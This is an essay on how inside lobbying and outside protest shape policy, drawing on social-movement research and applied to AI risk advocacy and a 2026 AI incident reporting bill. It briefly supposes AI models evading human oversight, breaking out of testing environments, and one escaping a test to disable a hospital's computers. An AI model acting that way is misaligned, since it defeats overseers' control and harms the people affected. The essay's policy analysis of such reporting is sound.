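# How Outside Pressure Shapes Insider Policy Change, and What This Implies for Advocacy on AI Risk

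## What are inside and outside strategies?

People who want to change a policy can pursue an inside strategy, an outside strategy or both. An inside strategy seeks change through direct contact with decision makers or by taking a position among them. Decision makers are people with formal power over the policy, such as legislators, ministers, regulators or company executives. An outside strategy seeks to get the public, voters, customers or the press to put pressure on them. Political scientists developed the distinction to study interest groups, and sociologists study much the same behaviour under the name of social movements. Much of the research is about how the two strategies affect each other. For example, a march outside a ministry might give an expert who advises the ministry more influence, or it might lead officials to stop consulting her.

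A bill in the US Congress illustrates the difference. On 25 June 2026 Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would make the companies behind the most advanced AI models tell the Secretary of Commerce about safety incidents, breaches of security and models with dangerous capabilities. Moran's office argued in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* that the United States had no clear and formal way to learn when something goes wrong. According to PYMNTS, citing Reuters, companies would have seven days to report an incident after discovering it, and the Commerce Department would have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious threats. A model's attempt to evade human oversight would count as an incident. Moran was the only sponsor at introduction, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026), and the bill went to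 the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

Suppose two people want this bill to become law. One is a former safety engineer who knows the committee's staff. She asks for a meeting and brings research they haven't had time to do themselves. She might bring a paper like *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which divides a reporting system into seven parts, including who files reports, who receives them, whether filers stay anonymous and what happens afterwards. The paper also draws lessons from nine cases in safety-critical industries. She may suggest some wording to the staff. Hardly anyone outside the building hears about the meeting.

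The other runs a campaign group. He collects signatures in committee members' districts, gives reporters a list of incidents that no company had to disclose, and brings a crowd to the hearing. His ask (the specific thing a campaign demands) is "make AI companies report", because it has to fit on a placard. He wants to raise the issue's salience, or how much attention the public and the press pay to it, because a congressman finds it harder to ignore a bill when his voters call about it.

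AI risk advocates try to get governments and AI companies to reduce the chance that advanced AI does severe harm, up to and including people losing control of it. Some use inside strategies, such as advising governments or working at AI companies, while others use outside strategies, such as marches and petitions. They disagree about whether each group helps or damages the other. AI risk advocacy has a short record, so much of the evidence has to come from older movements.

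### Definitions and tactics

*Outside Lobbying* (Kollman 1998), the standard American study, examines when interest group leaders in Washington mobilise the public to influence decisions in Congress. Kollman interviewed more than ninety group leaders and policy makers and compared the groups' positions with opinion polls. He concluded that leaders mostly appeal to the public when they think it already agrees with them, more to show legislators that support than to create it. Political scientists had previously tended to explain these appeals by the groups' internal needs, especially recruitment.

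European researchers made a similar distinction using different terms. Beyers (2004), in *Voice and Access*, distinguished public political strategies ("voice") from seeking direct contact with officials ("access") and examined how far European associations combine them. Binderkrantz and Krøyer (2012), in *Customizing strategy*, divided each category in two, giving four strategies, and distinguished a strategy (an overall approach) from a tactic (a specific activity). The table follows their division, adds some common tactics, and uses the reporting bill as the example.

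| Strategy | Route | Usual tactics | Applied to the reporting bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Inside | Answering consultations, sitting on expert groups, briefing civil servants | Advising the Commerce Department on which models to cover |
| Parliamentary | Inside | Meeting legislators and their staff, testifying, supplying draft text | Offering the committee a definition of "incident" |
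| Media | Outside | Press releases, contact with reporters, opinion articles | Getting a newspaper to cover an incident that no company had to report |
| Protest | Outside | Demonstrations, petitions, strikes, direct action | Petitioning in committee members' districts |

Inside tactics rest on an exchange in which officials and legislators grant a group access, and the group supplies technical expertise, money for a party, information about what its members will accept, or information about who else supports or opposes a policy. *Interest Groups in Public Policy* (Varone and Eichenberger, 2023) describes this exchange and adds court cases and popular votes to the list of outside tactics. It treats outside tactics as fallbacks for groups that could not get access.

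*Interest Group Strategies* (Binderkrantz 2005) surveyed all national interest groups in Denmark and found that most used both direct contact and indirect pressure, and that groups doing more of one tended to do more of the other. Wealthy groups with good access used the media heavily. These findings fit poorly with the claim that outside pressure is a fallback for groups without access. The claim fits confrontational tactics better, since only a minority of groups used civil disobedience or direct action, and those groups had less contact with public servants than the rest. The survey cannot show whether those groups lost access because of these tactics or used them because they lacked access.

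### What "inside" and "outside" run together

People commonly use "inside" and "outside" to describe at least four differences between advocates: whether they hold a position within the institution, whether their work is visible, whether their tone is friendly or hostile, and whether they ask for small or large changes. Much real advocacy fits neither the stereotype of the insider, an official or adviser who quietly and politely seeks a modest amendment, nor that of the outsider, who has no post, shouts in the street and wants everything changed.

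It is useful to classify strategies by the route the pressure takes. An inside strategy puts pressure directly on the person who decides, while an outside strategy does so through somebody else. A campaign group that privately briefs members of parliament is therefore using an inside tactic, even though its staff are outsiders who hold no office and may have been demonstrating the week before. A single organisation can use both routes on the same day.

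People inside government also use outside tactics. In December 1967 the National Organization for Women picketed the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency against job discrimination, because it let employers advertise jobs under separate headings for men and women. The *Washington Post* printed a photograph of one picketer, Mary Eastwood, with a caption that did not mention she worked for the federal government. Banaszak, who interviewed forty feminist insiders for *The Women's Movement Inside and Outside the State*, writes that many, if not most, of the other picketers were federal employees too. They came from the Departments of Justice and Labor, the Navy and the Central Intelligence Agency. Some colleagues helped plan the protest but did not picket because they feared their supervisors.

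Santoro and McGuire (1997), in *Social-Movement Insiders*, called such people institutional activists, meaning participants in a social movement who hold formal positions in government. The term can also cover someone who uses a post at a company to advance a movement's aims. Banaszak distinguishes institutional activists from mere allies. For example, President Kennedy set up a commission on the status of women, and many historians think he did so partly because women's votes had mattered in 1960 and because his party wanted to avoid a fight over the Equal Rights Amendment. An ally with such motives helps only while it suits him, whereas an institutional activist shares at least some of the movement's goals and so passes on information and coordinates with the people outside more freely.

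Both inside and outside tactics can also be friendly or confrontational. A company lobbyist who privately tells a minister that a new rule will send the next factory abroad is making a threat through an inside tactic. A professor who praises the same rule in a newspaper is using a friendly outside tactic.

How much a group asks for is a separate contrast, though it is the one people most readily merge with the others, because they assume that groups wanting a great deal must protest. Binderkrantz and Krøyer tested something close to this assumption. They asked 579 Danish groups about one goal each had recently pursued and how it had pursued it, expecting groups that sought change to rely on media and protest and defenders of the status quo to rely on officials. The effects they highlight concern other features of the goals. Groups with technically complicated goals lobbied civil servants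 harder, and groups pursuing general interests went to parliament and the media. Groups with divisible goals, which a decision maker can grant in part, were more active in every strategy, although Binderkrantz and Krøyer had expected goals that allow no compromise to push groups towards publicity and protest. Perhaps a group that can win part of what it wants has reason to try every strategy at once. A reporting rule is divisible in this sense, since the deadline can be three days or thirty. It is also technical and in the general interest, so on the Danish pattern its supporters would be active in all these venues. The results are self-reports from a 2008 survey that somewhat under half of the groups answered, so they describe what established associations do and provide little evidence about what works.

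### Where in the life of a policy each strategy counts

*The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010), a review of the sociological research, divides the making of a law into four stages: getting the issue on the agenda, settling the content of the bill, passing it, and implementing it. It concludes that protest has the most influence at the agenda stage.

*Winning Woman Suffrage One Step at a Time* (King, Cornwall and Dahlin, 2005), which followed suffrage bills through US state legislatures, suggests why. Its theory is that each stage has stricter rules and more serious consequences than the one before. A legislator risks little by introducing a bill, and doing so pleases the people who asked for it. A final vote may change the law, so a lukewarm supporter has reason to back out just when the movement is running short of money and volunteers. The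 records fitted this theory. Suffragists got legislators to take up the issue, but differences in the movement's tactics and organisation mattered less once a bill came to a vote.

Drafting legislation takes different skills from campaigning for it. A second federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require a report within 72 hours of a "critical safety incident", which includes loss of control of a model even if no one is hurt. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, whose author is not a lawyer, interprets this as covering any model that breaks out of its testing environment. If that interpretation is right, the government could receive a large number of reports a year instead of a handful. A crowd can demand that companies report incidents, but it can hardly negotiate the meaning of "control", and someone who can is probably already involved in the drafting.

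Low salience also favours that person. Varone and Eichenberger note that business associations do best where few people are watching and the debate is more technical than political. Groups happy with current policy therefore try to keep the conflict small, while challengers try to widen it by bringing in political parties and the press. So outside work may have a second use late in the process, when a bill is about to die quietly in committee.

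Enforcement comes last and gets the least attention from campaigners, though it determines how much effect a law has. The operative section of Moran's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), begins with the designation of covered models and with guidelines and regulations, details that officials work out after a law has passed. Public pressure has usually faded by then. Groups can still respond to consultations, sue over how an agency interprets the law, or have a sympathiser in the agency. A movement that can do none of these may find that the law it won is mostly symbolic.

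### Why credit is hard to assign

If Congress passed a reporting law, the engineer and the campaigner could each argue that their own work made the difference, and researchers would struggle to tell which of them was right.

The engineer's work left few traces. The federal employees Banaszak studied went largely unnoticed by both their own movement and the agencies that employed them, and she argues that this distorts the scholarship. When researchers overlook institutional activists, or class them as "allies", they credit the result to a favourable political climate that the movement had helped to create. Public claims of influence are also a poor sample of actual influence, because organisations have reasons to publicise some work and not other work. Varone and Eichenberger point out that a group that publicises a win can attract members, whereas one that gave confidential help to a committee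 has nothing to show. Some groups even stage protests they know will fail, to mobilise supporters.

If, as Kollman found, groups go public mainly when the public already agrees with them, campaigns will cluster on issues where change was likely anyway. For example, if ten bills each have a 60 per cent chance of passing and ten others a 10 per cent chance, whatever anyone does, and groups campaign only for the first ten, then on average six of those will pass and one of the others will. Campaigning will look six times as effective as silence even though it had no effect. This is an extreme case, and Kollman concluded in *Outside lobbying*, the dissertation on the same subject, that public appeals can influence policy. But the raw success rate of campaigns will tend to overstate their effect.

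*Lobbying strategies and success* (De Bruycker and Beyers, 2018) has the same difficulty despite using much better data, drawn from media coverage of 78 European Union proposals and more than 200 interviews with people who worked on them. It found that neither inside nor outside lobbying was inherently more successful. Outside lobbying was associated with success when the lobbyist's position already had support in the media debate and when the lobbyist belonged to a coalition. Publicity may have helped turn that support into policy, or the support may have been enough without it.

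Events can also influence insiders, outsiders and lawmakers at once. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes experts calling for mandatory reporting of high-consequence AI events while a database kept by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, showed incidents rising by almost half between April and October. Such a rise gives policymakers a reason to listen to the adviser, brings signatures to the campaigner's petition and worries the congressman, all in the same month. If a law follows, the incidents may have been the main cause. Amenta and colleagues allow more generally that the people a movement speaks for can gain things the movement did not cause.

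Researchers often settle for measuring preference attainment, which compares what a group asked for with what the final text contains. This is easy to apply, but it measures success rather than influence, since a group that asks for what was coming anyway counts as fully successful. It can also miss influence. A movement may lose its main demand and still win a large benefit for its supporters, or provoke a backlash that leaves them worse off than if it had never started.

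Scholars therefore disagree about how much social movements matter. Some think movements account for most of the important political change, while others think they rarely matter much compared with parties, institutions and other political actors. Amenta and colleagues found that most studies detect an influence, but these are mainly case studies of the largest movements, which makes them a poor basis for judging ordinary ones. They give more weight to studies that compare across movements, countries or issues, such as William Gamson's random sample of American challenger groups. For a single law, the best available substitute for such comparisons is to follow it stage by stage, asking at each stage who wanted the change before the campaign began and what the decision makers would probably have done without the campaign.

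## Why would a decision maker give in to outside pressure?

Knowing how a campaign could change a decision helps us work out what the decision maker would have done without it. Researchers have proposed four main mechanisms. Protest may give officials information about voters. It may create problems that the target wants to end. It may draw attention to an issue that a few specialists had been settling among themselves, or it may help sympathetic officials do something they already wanted to do. Several of these can operate at once, but they have different implications for how protesters should behave and whether protest helps an adviser working inside the institution.

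### Information

Politicians who want re-election know less than they would like about what voters care about. Lohmann (1993), in *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, treated protest as a way for them to learn. In her model, ordinary people have private information about which of two policies is better. A political leader cannot see this information, but she can see how many people protest. Taking part takes effort and one more marcher rarely matters, so everyone has a reason to leave it to others. Lohmann showed that some self-interested people may protest anyway, and that a rational leader will consider the size of the crowd when choosing a policy.

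Costly action is usually more informative than cheap action, and Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that voters in her district care about AI incident reporting. She expects a march with 60 per cent probability if they care and 20 per cent if they don't. In a hundred districts like hers, voters would care in 30, and 18 of those would see a march. Voters would not care in the other 70, and 14 of those would see one anyway. So if a march takes place, the chance that voters care is 18 in 32:

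P(care | march) = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 56%

A petition takes ten seconds to sign, so she expects one with 90 per cent probability if voters care and 80 per cent if they don't. If one appears, the same calculation gives 0.27 / 0.83, or about 33 per cent, which is only slightly above her earlier estimate. How far an action raises her estimate depends on how much likelier it is when voters care. The march is three times as likely when they do, but the petition is only slightly likelier. The absence of an easy action can still lower her estimate considerably. If no petition appears, it falls to about 18 per cent, the same as if no march appears.

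The leader in Lohmann's model also considers who has turned up. Some extremists march regardless of their private information, to manipulate her, so she discounts the turnout to account for them. She changes the policy only if her estimate of the number of other marchers, whom Lohmann calls activist moderates, passes a threshold. For example, if 5,000 people march against an AI company and she thinks 4,500 of them would march against any AI company, she learns from the other 500. A march of 2,000 people who had never protested before might influence her more. She also misses some information, because moderates who are nearly indifferent between the policies don't think marching is worthwhile.

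Ekmekci and Lauermann (2024), in *Informal Elections with Dispersed Information*, extended this kind of model to petitions and polls, and added a random number of activists whose presence makes turnout harder to interpret. They found that the burden of taking part can help officials learn from a protest, especially when the officials' preferences differ greatly from the citizens'. They also found that if few people attend because of what they know, officials barely react to turnout, which gives informed people less reason to attend. A small change in the burden can then end informative participation. Politicians who dislike a protest can exploit this fragility by casting doubt on the protesters' motives. One of their examples is Donald Trump's claim that people protesting against Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court were paid.

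Some evidence fits the theory. *Revealing Issue Salience via Costly Protest* (Gause, 2020) compared roll-call votes in three US Congresses of the 1990s with protests reported in the *New York Times*. Legislators were more likely to support the preferences of protesters than of non-protesters, and more likely to support low-income, minority and grassroots protesters than better-resourced ones. Costly signalling would predict this, since a group with little money can afford to protest only about what matters most to it. In *Demonstrating Power* (Wouters and Walgrave, 2017), Belgian politicians watched altered television reports of a demonstration. The protesters' apparent numbers, unity, worthiness and commitment affected how important the politicians thought the issue was and what they intended to do.

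The mechanism works only if the official doesn't already know what voters want and would act on it if she did. A good opinion poll could make a march redundant, and Bernardi, Bischof and Wouters (2020) note that researchers have rarely studied how the effect of protest relates to that of polls. Battaglini (2017), in *Public Protests and Policy Making*, showed that a policy maker cannot learn the right policy from a protest of any size if each citizen's information is too imprecise.

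### Cost

A campaign can also win concessions from a target that has learned nothing from it. *The Calculus of Compromise*, a chapter of Luders's (2010) book on the American civil rights movement, explains concessions by comparing two costs. The disruption cost is what a target loses if the campaign continues, and the concession cost is what it loses by granting the campaign's demands. In the simplest version, a target concedes when the disruption cost is higher. *Vacillators or Resisters?*, by Turner and De Fazio, sets out the four combinations of these costs that Luders distinguishes.

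| | Low concession cost | High concession cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Low disruption cost** | Conformer: follows local custom | Resister: opposes the movement firmly |
| **High disruption cost** | Accommodator: concedes | Vacillator: alternates between token concessions, negotiation and repression |

If this is right, public opinion can be a poor guide to how hard a target will fight. Most white southerners preferred segregation, but Luders argues that few of them gained much from segregated public accommodations or schools, so they would lose little by giving way. There was violence in segregationist strongholds, but broad, sustained opposition to the movement did not develop in most places. A campaign could win against a hostile majority if the majority did not care enough about its preference to accept losses to defend it.

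Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963 shows how targets in the same city can face different costs. Martin Luther King's organisation, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, had recently failed to desegregate the whole city of Albany, Georgia. According to Bhamwiki's *Birmingham Campaign*, the organisation then chose narrower goals for Birmingham, centred on downtown: desegregated shops, fair hiring, reopened parks and a biracial committee to oversee school desegregation.

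The downtown merchants were already vulnerable. In 1962 students at Miles College had urged black residents not to shop at their stores, and called this a "selective buying campaign" because Alabama law prohibited boycotts. Time's *The South* quoted a merchant who wanted only to know "how the hell to get out of it". White business leaders had also worried about the city's economic prospects since May 1961, when a mob beat Freedom Riders protesting against segregated buses (Alabama News Center, 2023). In early May 1963 the police arrested more than a thousand young demonstrators. On 7 May movement leaders decided to flood the business district with protesters (Alabama News Center, 2023).

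Three days later they reached a settlement, which Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Desegregation Settlement Reached* describes as an agreement with business leaders for limited reforms. According to Real Time 1960s' *Full Agreement Reached in Birmingham*, the terms reported at the time included desegregating facilities in large downtown stores within 90 days, promoting black employees and naming a biracial committee. The movement had reduced its demands and accepted promises instead of immediate action.

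The merchants look like accommodators in Luders's table. The protests were costing them trade, and segregated facilities probably earned them little. The main drawback of conceding was the anger of other white people, which a joint agreement may have reduced, since no shop had to integrate alone. ArcaMax's *Black economic boycotts of the civil rights era still offer lessons* reports that Sidney Smyer, the property tycoon who led the business elite's push for integration, said that month, "I'm still a segregationist". The pressure had changed his behavior, but he apparently still preferred segregation.

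The city's officials seem to have resisted the pressure. Mayor Arthur Hanes and Eugene "Bull" Connor, the commissioner of public safety, held out while segregationists accused the negotiators of a "sellout", according to Real Time 1960s' *Militant Segregationists Decry Birmingham Agreement*. Empty shops hurt these men less than they hurt the shopkeepers, and their political supporters expected them to defend segregation. But voters had already abolished the commission both men sat on and rejected Connor for mayor, so neither had much of a job left to protect. Connor may have been thinking about future elections, or he may have believed in segregation strongly enough to defend it even when doing so hurt him.

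Young (2024) extends the cost explanation to national law, arguing that the movement won the Civil Rights Act of 1964 because boycotts in Birmingham and elsewhere hurt white business owners. A model in Glaeser and Sunstein (2015), *A Theory of Civil Disobedience*, suggests another interpretation, in which protest planners try to influence voters both through the size of the unrest and by provoking a response from the authorities. On this view, the police dogs and fire hoses mattered because people elsewhere saw them. According to Bhamwiki's *Birmingham Truce*, a US Department of Justice lawyer helped negotiate the agreement, so the federal government was paying attention. We can't tell from Birmingham which explanation is better, because the same week of protest disrupted the shops and produced the pictures of the dogs and hoses.

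Northern Ireland provides a closer test of the theory, because Turner and De Fazio could read the cabinet's minutes. In 1968 a civil rights movement demanded fair access to public housing and a vote for every adult in local elections. Television cameras filmed the police attacking a march in Derry on 5 October. The British prime minister, Harold Wilson, then threatened to cut off money to Northern Ireland and to impose the voting reform himself. But Northern Ireland's cabinet feared that conceding the reform would turn its loyalist supporters against it. With both costs high, the government vacillated, as the table predicts. It banned civil rights marches in Derry, and on 22 November it announced a package of reforms that left out equal voting.

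William Craig, the minister of home affairs, faced much the same costs but resisted throughout, which led to his dismissal. Turner and De Fazio conclude that a model of decisions has to include ideology and emotion, but they concede that Craig might have been seeking a following among hardliners, in which case his resistance was calculated. The theory's main weakness is that an analyst who knows how a target behaved can usually find a cost that explains it. A fair test therefore has to estimate the costs from evidence that predates the decision, such as minutes or sales figures.

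Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued in *Poor People's Movements* (1977) that poor people win through mass defiance, such as strikes and riots, particularly when elections are unstable and politicians fear losing their majority. They thought organisers waste the opportunity when they respond to unrest by building formal membership groups, because they spend their energy on recruitment and relations with officials while the disruption that gave them leverage dies away.

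Massad's *Disruption, Organization, and Reform*, a critique of the book, disputes one of its main cases, Section 7(a) of the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, which recognised American workers' right to organise. Massad argues that Congress did not pass it in response to disruption, since there were very few strikes at the time. Strikes did push the federal government to clarify the policy afterwards. Other evidence also favours organisation. Amenta and colleagues report that in Gamson's sample of challenger groups the bureaucratic ones were more likely to win new advantages, and that in the American South a well-resourced civil rights movement with many organisations secured better implementation of policies. Piven and Cloward may be right that disruption can force decision makers to consider reform, but the gains will last only if some people stay organised after the disruption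 ends.

### Attention

A concession that is popular and easy to make may still never happen if nobody with power is thinking about the issue. In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), E. E. Schattschneider compared politics to a fight in front of a crowd, where the outcome depends on which onlookers join in. Suppose that twenty people in Washington follow AI incident reporting closely, and twelve of them oppose a strict rule while eight favour it. Press coverage then draws in another hundred people, of whom sixty favour the rule and forty oppose it. Without anyone changing their mind, there is now a majority for the rule, by 68 to 52.

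But a losing side that widens the conflict can't choose who joins. The coverage might also attract a party leader who sees an advantage in opposing the rule, or an industry that had not noticed the bill. If they mobilise against the campaign, it could face a larger opposing majority than before.

Political attention also tends to come suddenly. *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, starts from the fact that legislators can consider only a few issues at a time. They leave the rest to specialists in committees, agencies and industries, who usually share a view of what the issue is about and change policy in small steps, sometimes for decades. Then an accident or a campaign changes how other people see the issue, and rival committees, courts or state governments take it up. Their involvement produces more coverage, which draws in more people.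 Policy can change a great deal in a few years before a new group of specialists takes over. One of the book's main cases is American nuclear power, which a close circle of officials and companies promoted until its critics found other institutions willing to listen.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on interviews with people working on federal health and transport policy, describes how specialists develop and revise proposals for years, mostly without result. Separately, officials come to see some conditions as problems, and elections and shifts in the national mood change what is politically possible. When a pressing problem or a political change makes officials receptive, a policy window opens, and an advocate with a proposal ready can attach it to the problem. Windows often close quickly. For example, officials may feel they have dealt with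 the matter, or another issue may replace it.

This gives insiders and outsiders different jobs. Suppose an AI model escapes from a test and disables a hospital's computers, and for a few weeks members of Congress want to be seen to act. If the former safety engineer has already spent a year agreeing on a definition of "incident" with the committee's staff, the members have a bill they can advance. If she hasn't, they may set up a commission or take a draft from an AI company instead. The campaigner can't write the definition in those few weeks, but he can persuade people that the accident shows a gap in the law and keep them interested until the vote. The engineer needs that pressure because she can't easily get the committee to schedule her bill in an ordinary year.

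Protesters also need to be clear about what they want. *Loud and Clear* (2017), a study of protest and congressional attention, found that protests were more likely to affect policy when their messages were focused. From this point of view, the ideal slogan matches an existing bill.

Policy windows are much easier to identify afterwards than in advance, so Kingdon's account does little to help campaigners predict one. An accident can also produce a burst of attention without any protest or campaign. Bernardi and colleagues note that comparative studies find political elites pay more attention to an issue when protest about it increases, but that studies of the effect of protest more broadly have had mixed results. Legislators can respond to attention by holding a hearing and then doing nothing.

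### Allies

Edwin Amenta's political mediation theory is about which officials are in a position to respond to a movement. According to Amenta and colleagues, the movement must first mobilise many committed people and make plausible claims. It then succeeds if officials come to believe that helping its constituency would serve their own goals, or that refusing would harm them. A party leader might see a chance to win a new bloc of voters, and a civil servant might see support for her agency's mission. These officials then do what protesters can't, such as drafting a bill, voting for it or enforcing it.

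How hard a movement needs to push therefore depends on who holds office. If the governing party is sympathetic and professional civil servants support the cause, limited or symbolic protest is probably enough. If either is missing, the movement needs to be more assertive, which in this theory usually means threatening politicians' jobs. Amenta and colleagues observe that politicians typically fear losing office far more than they fear sit-ins. They think a movement seeking far-reaching national change in the United States probably needs five things at once: a favourable balance between the parties, an issue already on the agenda, strong mobilisation, credible claims, and a plausible way to reward friends and punish opponents at elections.

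Amenta developed the theory partly by studying the Townsend Plan, a Depression-era movement that demanded pensions of $200 a month for old people and gained almost a million members in 1934. *Age for Leisure?* (Amenta, Caren and Olasky, 2005) tested the theory on the wider pension movement, using state-level data on the main programme of old-age support and a 1939 Senate vote on pensions. It controlled for public opinion. Spending on old-age programmes rose significantly where legislators endorsed by the movement held office, and whether senators voted for the pension bill depended partly on the movement's electoral work.

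The Townsend Plan also shows that what attracts members can put off lawmakers. Opponents used the $200 figure to reduce public support for the movement's own bill, which offered much less. The movement's leaders were often at odds with its understaffed lobbyists in Washington, and the organisation could not present coherent testimony to Congress. It lacked the inside skill to make full use of the considerable outside pressure it had built.

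In the articles Amenta and colleagues reviewed, 50 movements had a positive effect, and in 47 of those cases the size of the effect depended on something else, most often the balance between the parties. This shows that context matters but doesn't confirm any particular account of how. A theory with many relevant conditions can also explain almost any failure as the absence of one of them. And if sympathetic officials are necessary, some of them might have acted without a protest, which again makes it hard to assign credit.

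### What the theories predict about combining strategies

All four mechanisms leave room for inside and outside work to help each other, but under different conditions.

| Mechanism | Combining should help most when | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Officials are unsure what voters want, and each side brings separate evidence | Cheap, predictable protest moves officials as much as costly protest by unexpected people |
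| Cost | Insiders can offer a target an end to the disruption in return for a concession | Targets concede equally often whether or not the campaign hurts them |
| Attention | Insiders have a proposal ready before attention rises | Sudden attention produces the same laws whether or not a proposal existed |
| Allies | Sympathetic officials hold power but need public support to act | Protest works as well on hostile governments as on sympathetic ones |

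On the information theory, two signals that are too weak separately can be enough together. Suppose the official with the 30 per cent estimate will sponsor the reporting bill only if she is at least 65 per cent sure that voters care. The march alone raises her estimate to 56 per cent. If the engineer first shows her a local poll that raises it to 45 per cent, the same march raises it to 71 per cent, and she sponsors the bill. This works only if she learns something from the march that she did not learn from the poll. If she discovers that the engineer's employer paid for the marchers' coaches, she may discount the crowd almost entirely, so on this theory close coordination can weaken both the engineer and the marchers.

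The cost theory favours closer ties, because a target gains more from conceding if that stops the protests. An inside negotiator is therefore stronger when she can credibly promise that they will stop. King's chronology in *Freedom Now!* dates the suspension of mass demonstrations in Birmingham to 8 May, two days before the agreement. In Northern Ireland, the main civil rights association called a truce after the reforms, but a student group, People's Democracy, planned another march. A government that makes concessions and still faces protests has less reason to concede again. A radical flank could therefore strengthen moderates by raising the disruption cost, or weaken them by making their promises worthless.

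The theories disagree most about whom outsiders should target. According to the information theory, a march won't sway an official who already knows that her voters care. According to the cost theory, protesters should choose targets who are vulnerable to disruption and could give in without losing much, whether or not they are sympathetic. Political mediation theory predicts that protest achieves most where officials already want to help, and that a hostile government will act only if it faces a credible threat at the next election.

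## Does protest change what governments do?

Protests tend to happen when politics is already changing, so they can get credit for laws that would have passed anyway. To avoid this mistake, researchers mainly either study many protests at once instead of picking the famous ones, or look for protests that were larger or smaller for a reason unrelated to politics, such as the weather.

### Fourteen waves of American protest

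The broadest recent study, *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests* (Gethin and Pons, 2024), found that most protests changed very little. It covered 14 waves of U.S. protest between 2017 and 2022, on subjects including guns, immigration, the environment, race and women's rights, and tracked tweets, Google searches, surveys, election results and politicians' behaviour before and after each wave began. The protests set off a lot of online activity but had minimal effects on opinions, votes, or the policies that legislators proposed and adopted. The exception was the Black Lives Matter protests after a police officer killed George Floyd in 2020, which increased both legislative activity on racial issues and support for the Democratic Party.

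Gethin and Pons's *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, explains how they tried to separate the effects of protests from everything else going on. They searched a database of about 110,000 events for sudden jumps in protest on one topic. Comparing the whole country before and after a jump captures any national effect of the protests, but also the effect of whatever set them off, so they repeated the comparison using only six waves that had no immediate trigger. They also compared counties with a lot of protest to counties with little. This removes anything that affected the whole country equally, but it would miss a march that changed minds everywhere through television.

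The extra online interest disappeared within two weeks. For most waves, the estimated effects on opinion were close to zero and precise enough to rule out a large effect. Size does not explain why the Floyd protests were the exception. The 2017 Women's March drew more people in the same database, over 4 million, but had no consistent effect on attitudes or votes.

Gethin and Pons interpret the Floyd protests as evidence that rule-breaking protests achieve more than orderly ones. One wave out of 14 is weak evidence for that, particularly one that began with a killing on video and had exceptional press coverage. They also cite Reny and Newman (2021), who found that racial attitudes became more liberal across the country after Floyd's death, but no more so in places with more protest. The killing itself may therefore have changed more minds than the local marches did.

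All 14 protest waves were for liberal causes, and they took place when most Americans had already chosen a side. A movement raising an unfamiliar issue might persuade more people. The surveys would also have missed effects that take decades to appear.

### Using the weather

Suppose two similar counties each plan a rally for the same day, and it rains in only one. The rain reduces turnout there for a reason unrelated to the county's politics. If the two counties vote differently at the next election, the larger rally in the dry county is a plausible reason.

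Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) used this idea in *Do Political Protests Matter?* to study the Tea Party, a conservative movement that opposed the Obama administration's taxes and spending. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended its more than 500 rallies on 15 April 2009, the deadline for filing tax returns. Rain reduced attendance by 51 to 58 per cent, according to BSI Economics' *Do protests influence politicians?*. Madestam and colleagues compared 2,758 counties, allowing for each county's likelihood of rain at that time of year, its 2008 vote and its population's make-up.

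In the 2010 elections to the House of Representatives, the Republican share of the vote was 1.55 percentage points higher in counties where the day of the 2009 rallies had been dry. For a county of 100,000 people, the estimates imply that dry weather added about 83 protesters and about 1,040 Republican votes, or more than 12 votes per added protester. The number of Democratic votes hardly changed, so the rallies seem to have worked mainly by getting conservatives to vote.

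People who met at the rallies went on to organise together, which makes twelve votes per protester more plausible than if the effect came from a single afternoon. Dry weather in 2009 increased the number of local Tea Party organisers by about 13 per cent and roughly doubled attendance at the following year's rallies. Eighteen months later, people in dry districts were still about 6 percentage points more likely to support the movement strongly.

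The rallies also affected Congress. The American Conservative Union, a lobbying group, scores each member from 0 to 100 on selected votes. In 2010, members from dry districts scored about 3 to 4 points higher, or roughly one extra conservative vote out of 24. Democrats from dry districts were about 9 percentage points more likely to retire. The effect on voting records did not fade between 2009 and 2010, although signalling theory predicts that it would once legislators had other ways to learn what their voters wanted.

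Critics have two main objections to this method. The first is that neighbouring counties share the same weather, as the statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *When do protests affect policy?* (2017), so a storm that soaks 300 counties is closer to one piece of evidence than to 300. Madestam and colleagues tested for this by repeating the analysis with rainfall on other April days between 1980 and 2008, when there were no Tea Party rallies. If shared weather often produced false results, rain on some of those days should have seemed to affect the 2010 election as much as rain on the rally day did. None of them showed as large a combined effect.

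The other objection is that rain might affect votes by some route other than the rally. Research that uses the weather in this way assumes there is no such route, and Mellon's *Rain, rain, go away* draws on 289 studies to list 194 ways that assumption might fail. The test with other dates helps here too, because rain's ordinary effects, such as keeping people away from the shops, would occur on any date. But the test can't rule out an effect specific to the rally day, such as reporters staying at home. The result for Congress is also less robust than the one for elections. When Madestam and colleagues measured rain only within ten miles of a district's centre, the effect on members' 2009 scores was no longer statistically significant.

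Other researchers have used the weather to study different protests. The table draws on *Do Protests Work?*, an online review of these natural experiments.

| Protest | Estimated effect | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Tea Party, 2009 | Republican vote share 1.55 points higher in dry counties | Neighbouring counties share weather |
| Women's March, 2017 | Higher turnout and more votes for women candidates in 2018 | Rain alone did not predict attendance, so the researchers combined several weather measures |
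| Black Lives Matter, 2020 | Higher Democratic vote share that year | Weather in six of nine comparison periods also predicted the vote |
| Earth Day, 1970 | More support for environmental spending, and fewer birth defects a decade later | A clear effect on only one of five pollutants |

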